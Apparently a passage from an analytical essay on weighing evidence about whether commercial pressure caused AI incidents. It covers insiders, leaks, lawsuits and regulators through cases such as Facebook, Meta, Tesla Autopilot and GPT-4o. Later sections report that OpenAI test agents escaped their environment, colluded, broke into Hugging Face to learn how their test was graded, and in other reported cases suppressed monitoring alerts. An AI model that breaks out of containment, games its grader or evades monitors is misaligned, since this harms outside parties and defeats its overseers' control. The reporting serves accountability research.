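But an analyst who writes ten questions about blood thinners after the man is in hospital has the benefit of hindsight. It would be fairer to use a general medical test published before the launch, or to ask a pharmacist who hasn't heard about the incident to write 100 ordinary questions. If three of those concerned drug combinations, asking each of the three once would give about a 66% chance of at least one dangerous answer, and asking each ten times would make one almost certain. The company would also have to notice the dangerous answer,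 because one bad answer out of 100 could look like a score of 99%.

Similar doubts apply to GPT-4o. sjadler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company should definitely have had tests for sycophancy, but also asked what those tests would have shown. Outsiders could have tried to answer that by testing the GPT-4o update, but only during the few days it was available.

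An outside experiment can show that a cheap test would have caught the problem, but not why nobody ran it. The chatbot gives the same answers whether its testers never thought of drug combinations or a manager cut the medical test to meet the deadline. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations is therefore 1, however many times the analyst repeats the experiment.

Experiments can still come close to ruling out commercial pressure as a cause. The earlier estimate of about 50% for the but-for test assumed a 70% chance that the medical test would have caught the bad advice. If experiments raise that chance to 95%, the overall estimate rises only to about 68%, because the other two estimates stay the same. If they show that the fault was so rare that the test had only a 5% chance of catching it, the overall estimate falls to about 4%. In that case, the manager may well have cut the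 test to save the launch date, but running it would almost certainly not have kept the man out of hospital.

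## Evidence from whistleblowers and leaked documents

Experiments on the chatbot in the ibuprofen case can't show why nobody ran the medical test, but someone who worked at the company may know. They may be able to say what the company knew beforehand, who objected, and what reason the person in charge gave for going ahead. Insiders are therefore most useful for testing the third explanation, commercial pressure.

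### Four kinds of insider evidence

A single news story can mix several kinds of evidence that deserve very different weights:

| Kind of evidence | Example from the ibuprofen case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document written at the time | The manager's message: "Drop the medical test or we miss the date" | It may be one line from a longer argument |
| First-hand testimony | "I was in the meeting when she cut the test" | The witness now knows that a man was hurt |
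| Second-hand testimony | "A colleague told me she cut it because of the date" | The colleague may have been guessing |
| Opinion | "They only care about growth" | It would sound the same after any launch |

Documents are usually the best of these sources because hindsight can't change them. Second-hand testimony still helps a journalist decide whom to call next.

Open letters from employees tend to be mostly opinion. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. An analyst could not use such a letter to explain a particular incident. In fairness, the signers also complained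 that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

### How to weigh an insider's account

Suppose a former tester tells a journalist that her manager cut the medical test to save the launch date. The journalist could check six things:

1. Her position and access. She would know which tests her team had planned, and may have been in the room when the manager cut one. She probably wouldn't know why executives moved the launch date. The journalist should judge each claim separately.
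2. Dated records. The journalist should ask her for the order of events before showing her any documents. If they show that the cut came before the date moved, her explanation fails, however honest she is. Getting a minor date wrong matters much less.
3. Independent corroboration. A second tester who heard the story from her adds almost nothing. A salesperson who remembers promising customers the new date adds more, because he learned about it separately and has no stake in defending the testers.
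4. Motive. She may be suing the company or working for a rival. That is a good reason to check what she says, but it doesn't make a genuine message any less genuine. The company's spokesperson has a motive too.
5. The cost to her. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Among employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. Someone who accepts that risk is probably sincere, but she can still be wrong about what her manager was thinking.
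6. What the leak leaves out. She chose which messages to hand over, and may never have had access to others.

That last check can matter more than all the others. Suppose one in 1,000 messages at a careful company sounds reckless, compared with one in 100 at a careless company. A message drawn at random is then ten times as likely to sound reckless if it comes from the careless company. But a leaker who can search 10,000 messages should find about ten reckless ones at the careful company and 100 at the careless one. She can produce a reckless message from either company, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

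A message that names both the medical test and the launch date is much stronger evidence, because a leaker would have trouble finding one at a company where the date didn't matter. The journalist should also ask for the rest of the thread, in case the manager later changed her mind.

### How often insiders are right

There seems to be no good figure for how often whistleblowers at AI companies turn out to be right. Dyck and colleagues started from lawsuits that looked serious and asked who had exposed the fraud. Their sample would leave out most employees who made false accusations, so it can't provide this figure.

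The closest available data on how often insiders' claims are true comes from internal hotlines. NAVEX, a company that sells them, collects figures from thousands of organisations on what happened to employees' reports. In its 2024 benchmark report, the median organisation had at least partly substantiated about 45% of the reports it closed in the previous year. The organisations were investigating themselves, and many of the complaints concerned ordinary workplace disputes. An unsubstantiated report can also be true, since the investigator may not have found enough evidence. So 45% is a poor starting probability for a claim about an AI launch, but it is a reason not to assume that insiders are always right or usually malicious.

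### Frances Haugen's Facebook documents

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the US securities regulator. Many concerned a 2018 change that made Facebook's feed-ranking algorithm favour posts likely to attract comments and reshares. The company's own researchers later warned that this rewarded outrage and misinformation.

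The *Journal* reported that in April 2020 staff asked the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to extend a fix that reduced the spread of such posts. An employee wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg didn't want to apply it broadly if that meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", the company's measure of engagement. This note is close to the decision record that analysts usually lack, because it identifies the proposal, the decision-maker and the reason. But it is an employee's summary of what Zuckerberg said, and it doesn't show why he cared about the measure.

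Zuckerberg replied that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content, so it would make no sense for Facebook to promote anger for profit. He also said the company had made the 2018 change knowing people would spend less time on Facebook. These are reasonable objections to the claim that Facebook *wanted* to make people angry, but they are a weaker answer to the 2020 memo, which implies only that Facebook would not give up much engagement to reduce a known problem.

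Facebook also pointed out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. Those facts are relevant to her testimony about the executives' motives, but not to the documents she copied, which other people had written.

The most famous slide in the leak had the headline "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. It added that for each of 11 other issues, such as loneliness, more of the girls struggling with it said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The documents show that Facebook knew some users blamed Instagram for making them feel worse, but the research relied on what teenagers said about themselves, so it doesn't show that Instagram caused any particular girl's illness.

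### Meta's chatbot guidelines

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The document allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

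Suppose one of these chatbots had flirted with a child. Without the guidelines as evidence, Meta could plausibly have blamed a fault in the model or said that its testers had never considered the possibility. The guidelines make both explanations much harder to believe, because somebody had written down that this behavior was acceptable. The chatbot would have passed any test based on them. An analyst would still need to show that Meta used the guidelines to train or test the version that the child talked to.

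Three departments approved the document, which is hard to reconcile with Meta calling the examples "erroneous". But people who approve a document that long may not read every example.

The guidelines don't give a reason for the rule about children. Horwitz also reported, citing two people who had worked on Meta's AI products, that in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded managers for rolling out chatbot companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. If that is accurate, it shows pressure to make the chatbots more engaging, but it doesn't connect that pressure to the rule, which a lawyer might have written badly for other reasons. The document's edit history and comments would be the obvious place to look for a connection.

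### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. About two months later it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case.

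OpenAI's first statement accused the three researchers of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company later said all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns.

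Each researcher describes a different conversation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), she had been given that access for recruiting. She says she asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it, and that she reported opening a sensitive email within minutes of doing so.

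The three researchers know what OpenAI told them, but not what executives said to each other. OpenAI has the investigation file, but it did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken. Both sides have a great deal to lose. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). That could mean they were hiding a leak, but disappearing messages are also a common precaution among people who discuss sensitive work. The setting would have deleted evidence that might have cleared the researchers as well as evidence against them.

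The two accounts may describe the same conduct, since Korbak's messages to METR could be what OpenAI calls mishandling information. The dispute would then be about whether he broke a rule and whether that was the real reason for firing him. Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext and believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes him. To test that, an outsider would need the written policy from the time and a record of how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same thing. The researchers claim in their letter that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". If so, it would have been easy to break a rule by accident or to enforce one selectively.

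Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. He helps AI whistleblowers, so he knows the subject well but is not neutral. His argument is opinion and adds no evidence about why OpenAI fired these three people.

Even proof of retaliation would not explain the Hugging Face breach, because a company's treatment of its critics does not establish whether its mistake was honest or reckless.

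A less publicised claim bears more directly on the cause. In late October, 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI that two employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, it covers everything an insider can report: what the company knew, who objected, and why it went ahead. But the account is indirect. Constantin is describing the lawmakers' letter, which cites the *New York Times*, and the words about shipping on time could be an executive's or an employee's summary.

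The claim that commercial pressure caused the incident also has to pass the but-for test. OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, which suggests that better monitoring could have stopped it. However, the people who built those monitors already knew about the breach, and somebody would still have had to act on the alert. The original warnings are worth finding because the case for commercial pressure would be strong if they specifically mentioned agents escaping from tests and the executives' reply mentioned a release date.

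### What the law protects

Most of these insiders had little legal protection. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who says that California generally protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company. It doesn't protect those who go to the press or to private safety organisations, and Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't protect the latter. Companies have real secrets to keep, but these limits mean that the law mostly protects disclosures that outside analysts will never see.

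Here is how the main laws would treat the tester in the ibuprofen case:

| Law | Which reports it covers | Would it protect the tester? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Dangers from a catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53 itself, reported to the authorities or internally by staff who handle serious safety risks | Probably not, because one man's bleeding is not a catastrophe |
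| The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to its own rules from August 2026 | Breaches of the AI Act, reported internally or to the authorities, and to the press in limited circumstances | Only if she reasonably believed that cutting the test broke the Act |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody broke a law | Probably, if Congress passed it and she went to the authorities or her managers |

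SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, by Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026). They favour the federal whistleblower bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections. Congress had passed neither by late August.

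The EU directive is stronger than American law in some ways. If a worker suffers for making a protected report, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason, which would matter a lot in a dispute like OpenAI's. But the EU has postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so fewer rules apply to employers for now.

The biggest gap in this evidence concerns conduct that is dangerous but legal. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or broken regulations, and no law required the company to test its chatbot on drug combinations. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model could escape its test environment and told the government. It is unclear whether current law would protect that person. Commercial pressure often works through decisions that are legal, such as cutting a voluntary test, so much of the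 evidence an analyst would want falls into this gap.

Reporting a concern internally carries risks too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says he had received an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has said it did not fire him over his security concerns. In January 2026, it fired a safety executive who had objected to a risky product launch. The company cited sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor other employees can tell who is right in either case, and that uncertainty may be enough to keep employees quiet.

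### Confidentiality and equity

Private contracts can stop people from speaking even when the law would allow it. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and said it would release past employees from the agreements.

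"A Right to Warn" called on all AI companies to give up such agreements and to let employees speak publicly if internal channels failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline". Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, credited the company for changing its policy but said employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to FinGaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Even without any agreement, employees who keep their shares lose money if their disclosures hurt the company.

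All of this affects how much outsiders can infer when no insider comes forward. Suppose 20 people would know if a deadline had led the company to cut the medical test, and each has a 2% chance of saying so publicly. The chance that all 20 stay quiet is about 67%. If an analyst starts with a 25% probability that commercial pressure mattered, their silence lowers it only to about 18%. With better protection, each might have a 10% chance of speaking. The chance that nobody does would then be about 12%, and silence would lower the analyst's estimate to about 4%. (This assumes that the 20 decide independently, whereas in practice one firing can frighten all of them at once.)

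## Evidence obtained by courts and regulators

An employee who is afraid to talk to a journalist may still have to answer questions in a lawsuit. If the man in the ibuprofen case sued the company, his lawyers could demand the test plan, the launch calendar and the manager's messages.

### How a lawsuit produces evidence

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what the defendant did. In American courts the next stage is discovery, when each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer written questions. Lawyers can also take depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before trial. A company can object that a request is too broad or covers advice from its lawyers, and the judge rules on the objection.

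Copyright suits show how much evidence courts can order AI companies and their executives to provide. According to Anderson Kill's *OpenAI’s Discovery Dispute* (2025), a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. In another case against OpenAI, listed in Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*, a judge ordered Anthropic's chief executive to sit for a six-hour deposition. The plaintiffs had argued that he was responsible for OpenAI's training datasets when he worked there.

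The public doesn't see most of this evidence. A protective order limits who can look at confidential material and what they can do with it. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes one that let lawyers for the *New York Times* examine ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection. Outside analysts usually have to wait until a document becomes an exhibit in open court.

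Lawsuits often settle before the evidence becomes public. The defendant typically pays without admitting anything, and the documents stay private. A settlement is weak evidence of what caused an incident, since a company might pay because it has found a damaging email or just because a trial would cost more.

Courts can also punish a company for destroying evidence. A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant records. If it deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume that those records were unfavourable to the company. The missing records are then much stronger evidence than an omission from a postmortem.

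### From allegation to admission

News stories often introduce very different kinds of legal evidence with the same phrase, "according to court documents". Here is how I would grade them:

| Evidence | Example from the ibuprofen case | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation in a complaint | "The company cut medical testing to beat a rival" | The plaintiff's theory. Lawyers need some basis for it, but they don't need proof yet. |
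| Exhibit | The manager's message about the test | As much as the document itself shows, once someone has checked the rest of the thread |
| Sworn testimony | The manager says under oath why she cut the test | More than an interview, because lying is a crime and the other side can ask questions. She can still misremember. |
| Verdict | A jury finds that the chatbot was defective and caused the bleeding | Jurors heard both sides, but they answered only the legal questions and usually gave no reasons. |
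| Admission | The company concedes that it cut the test to save the date | Usually the strongest evidence against the company, though lawyers word admissions narrowly |

A company's formal answer to a complaint is weak evidence, like the complaint itself, except where the company concedes something. A judge's refusal to dismiss a case doesn't show that the allegations are true, because at that stage the judge assumes they are and decides only whether they would add up to a valid claim.

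A verdict can rest on fairly weak evidence, because most civil claims need only be more likely true than false. Suppose jurors think it 70% likely that the company was careless and 70% likely that its carelessness caused the bleeding. Both findings meet the standard, so the man wins, but if the two are independent, there is only a 49% chance that both are true.

### What a court means by a cause

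A court has to decide whether one party should pay another, whereas an accident investigator looks for anything that could help prevent the next accident. The court usually starts by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct (the but-for test), then asks whether the conduct and the harm are linked closely enough to justify liability. A defendant may avoid liability if a later event (a superseding cause) was so unforeseeable that courts treat it as breaking the causal link.

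This can leave the question of commercial pressure unanswered. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The man could win without anyone finding out why the company had no medical test. Motive matters more if he asks for punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct.

Courts also exclude evidence that an investigator would want. If the company adds a medical test the day after the man goes into hospital, federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use that change to prove negligence or a defect, because allowing it would discourage companies from fixing problems.

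### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

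Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla. They wanted the car's detailed record of the crash, but Tesla said it didn't have the record. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then found the data on a chip from the car, and that Tesla later said in court that its servers had held a copy all along. Tesla denied hiding the data on purpose.

Until then, the case had depended heavily on McGee's account and on what was left of the car. The plaintiffs could now argue that the software had detected the SUV and a person beside it but had not prevented the crash. ConsumerAffairs' *Jury blames Tesla software in Florida death* reports expert testimony that the software failed to detect the intersection. Both could be true, since software can detect an SUV without detecting that the road is about to end. Engineers would need to know which failure mattered,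 because better detection won't help if the software doesn't respond correctly to what it detects.

The jury found in August 2025 that a defect in the car was a legal cause of the crash, according to Exlitem. Tesla had argued that McGee's negligence was a superseding cause. The jurors assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla.

That division explains why news reports give different totals for the same verdict. Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports compensatory damages of $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, or $129 million in total. Tesla's 33% share was about $43 million, and $200 million in punitive damages brought the amount it owed to $243 million. The $329 million in some headlines also includes McGee's share.

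If McGee had been watching the road, he would almost certainly have stopped. If the jury was right about the defect, a better design would also have prevented the crash. McGee's inattention and the defect are then both but-for causes, and each has a responsibility of 1 on Halpern and Chockler's measure. The jury's percentages are closer to what Halpern calls blame, so the 33% does not mean that Tesla caused a third of the crash. Another jury might well have split the percentages differently.

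The verdict also doesn't show which failure the jury had in mind. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main theories of the defect: that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. Mary Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, testified that GM and Ford monitored drivers' eyes, while Tesla required only an occasional touch of the steering wheel. Her testimony suggests that Tesla had an alternative but doesn't explain why the company didn't use it.

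Two experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) suggested that Tesla's aggressive marketing and safety claims had angered the jury. They did not suggest that the missing data had. However, they had not read the trial transcripts, and the jurors gave no reasons.

Tesla maintained that McGee was "solely at fault" (Straight Arrow News, *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*). Its lawyers asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that references to Elon Musk had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). In 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused, finding that the trial evidence supported the verdict. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* adds that Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement. If Tesla had accepted,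 the public might never have learned about the data on its servers.

### The claim that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week

The allegation that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing comes from a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three anonymous sources said some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to hurry to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. One said OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party" before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The testers completed the evaluations in a single week.

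A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the team had a week for testing. He conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it, but said a week was enough to finish the tests. The team had done practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders in April that if the results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that had already been tested. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners".

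Both sides agreed that the testing took a week, but they disagreed about whether that was enough. The tests covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and did not examine how ChatGPT talks to a suicidal teenager.

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Sam Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, to get ahead of a Google event the next day. It also alleges that OpenAI squeezed "months of planned safety evaluation into just one week, according to reports".

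The complaint alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time and that "months" of testing had been planned, neither of which the *Post* had reported. The family's lawyers may have had other sources, but they quote the preparedness team member's concessions and leave out his view that a week was enough. They also quote William Saunders, a former engineer, on safety work that was "rushed and not very solid". According to the *Post*, Saunders resigned in February 2024, so he can't have watched the tests that spring.

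Later complaints repeat the claim with more confidence. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) states as fact that Altman "compressed months of safety testing into a single week", without the words "according to reports". Both it and Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) use the same quotation about the party. The *Post* had attributed that remark to a person familiar with the matter, but the Lines complaint says an employee "revealed" it and the Carrier complaint says an employee "admitted" it. All three lawsuits rely on the same anonymous person, so an analyst would be wrong to count them as three sources.

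In its formal answer in the Raine case, OpenAI says GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI also relies on Section 230, a law that shields websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. The company said publicly that the original complaint quoted Adam Raine's chats selectively, and that OpenAI had given the court the full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's filing "disturbing" and accused the company of trying to find fault in everyone else, Carrier Management (2025) reports.

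The answer is also only one side's account, but it identifies the evidence an analyst would want to see, which is the mental health tests with their dates and scores.

The complaint contains some better evidence about those tests from OpenAI's own publications. GPT-4o scored 100% on one measure of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent single messages, but 73.5% in longer conversations, a result OpenAI reported only in August 2025. OpenAI also wrote that month that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. These statements are close to admissions of an evaluation gap. However, the second test may also have used harder questions, and the statements don't show what OpenAI knew in May 2024.

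They also make the one-week claim less important. If OpenAI had planned to test GPT-4o on single messages, several more weeks of the same tests would probably have produced more perfect scores. For the launch date to be a but-for cause of Adam's death, OpenAI would have needed to use the extra time to test long conversations about self-harm, find the weakness, and fix it so that the fix still worked the following April.

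The complaint makes a separate allegation that fits the harm better. Five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced guidelines that told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. Under the new ones, it was to encourage people to seek support but "should not change or quit the conversation". The wording is public, so anyone can check it. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged, but that motive is unproven. Someone at OpenAI may instead have thought it was cruel to tell a suicidal person "I can't answer that". Emails from the people who drafted the change could help show why they made it.

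The court has not yet reached that question. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), a judge agreed in February to coordinate the Raine suit with 11 others and paused them all, including any discovery motions, until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination over the Raines' opposition. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December there were 33 suits, and the two sides were arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, strict product liability would not apply, and the families would depend more on proving negligence, which would make OpenAI's testing decisions more important.

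As of early December 2026, no public exhibit, testimony or ruling appears to have tested the one-week claim. The best evidence for it is still the *Post*'s article, mainly the part that OpenAI's representative confirmed.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state says OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

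Courts treat harm as foreseeable, roughly, if a reasonable company would have expected that kind of harm. Hindsight bias is a serious danger, so warnings from before July matter most. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That would help show the attack was foreseeable only if OpenAI had discovered the problem beforehand.

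The most interesting allegation in the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. If those figures are right and count the same kind of event, outsiders knew about no more than a third of the incidents. The dates of the undisclosed incidents would be very useful. If a dozen escapes had happened in the spring, for example, it would be much harder to call the July attack a surprise. For now, the public has only the state's summary of what OpenAI acknowledged.

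Neither Xinhua's nor Boone's account mentions an allegation that a particular deadline or launch led OpenAI to skip a safeguard. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls illegal, but the state can seek that money without proving why OpenAI adopted them. Florida's Attorney General alleges a motive much more bluntly, accusing OpenAI of an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" in a complaint filed in June over harm to ChatGPT users. That motive could apply to any decision OpenAI has made in years, so it barely helps explain a particular one.

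OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards. The comparison with other labs is reasonable evidence that the problem is technically hard. However, if the labs knew about the problem before July, the comparison also supports the state's claim that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

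California may have an unusual source of decision records. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico. If that committee discussed the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, its minutes could show what its members knew and whether anyone mentioned a schedule.

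### What regulators and legislatures can compel

Government bodies can sometimes demand evidence without waiting for an injured person to sue. Here is what the main ones can do, and what they had publicly done about the 2026 attacks by early December:

| Body | What it can demand | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents and information about general-purpose AI models, and access to evaluate them | Reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic |
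| US state attorneys general | Documents and testimony by subpoena, then discovery if they sue | California subpoenaed OpenAI and sued. Others sent letters. |
| Committees of Congress | Documents and testimony by subpoena | Individual members sent letters and asked for a hearing |

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The AI Act also lets it fine companies for giving incomplete or misleading answers. The Act's articles on information requests and evaluations do not mention questioning employees under oath, as an American lawyer would do to find out why a manager cut a test.

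It is unclear whether these powers cover the tests that went wrong. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this covers the attacks. But the exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended its test to be isolated, which favours the company, but the agents broke into a real platform. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

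American attorneys general acted sooner. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in early August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records of the incidents. Such an early letter can be more useful than a later lawsuit, because a company that has received one will find it hard to justify deleting records. California served its subpoena on September 30 and sued less than seven weeks later.

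Official letters and press releases can contain mistakes too. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI was testing its models internally when they escaped. An analyst relying on the press release might look for pressure to launch a product instead of examining decisions about how to run the test.

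A congressional committee can go further than either, because it can ask about motive even if nobody broke a law, and it can publish what it finds. The House committee that investigated Boeing did both. After the 2026 attacks, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic asking about their security, and Representative Greg Casar called for both chief executives to testify. Blunt Rochester and Casar were Democrats in a Republican-controlled Congress, so neither could issue a subpoena, and the companies could choose what to send them.

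## Investigations carried out inside the company by outsiders

A company that wants an outside opinion can open its records to outsiders within days, whereas a lawsuit can take years to obtain them. However, the company then decides who comes in and what they see. OpenAI opened its records this way in July 2026, after agents it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

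The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

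The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way and were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, and less to steal the answers. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that a grader would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

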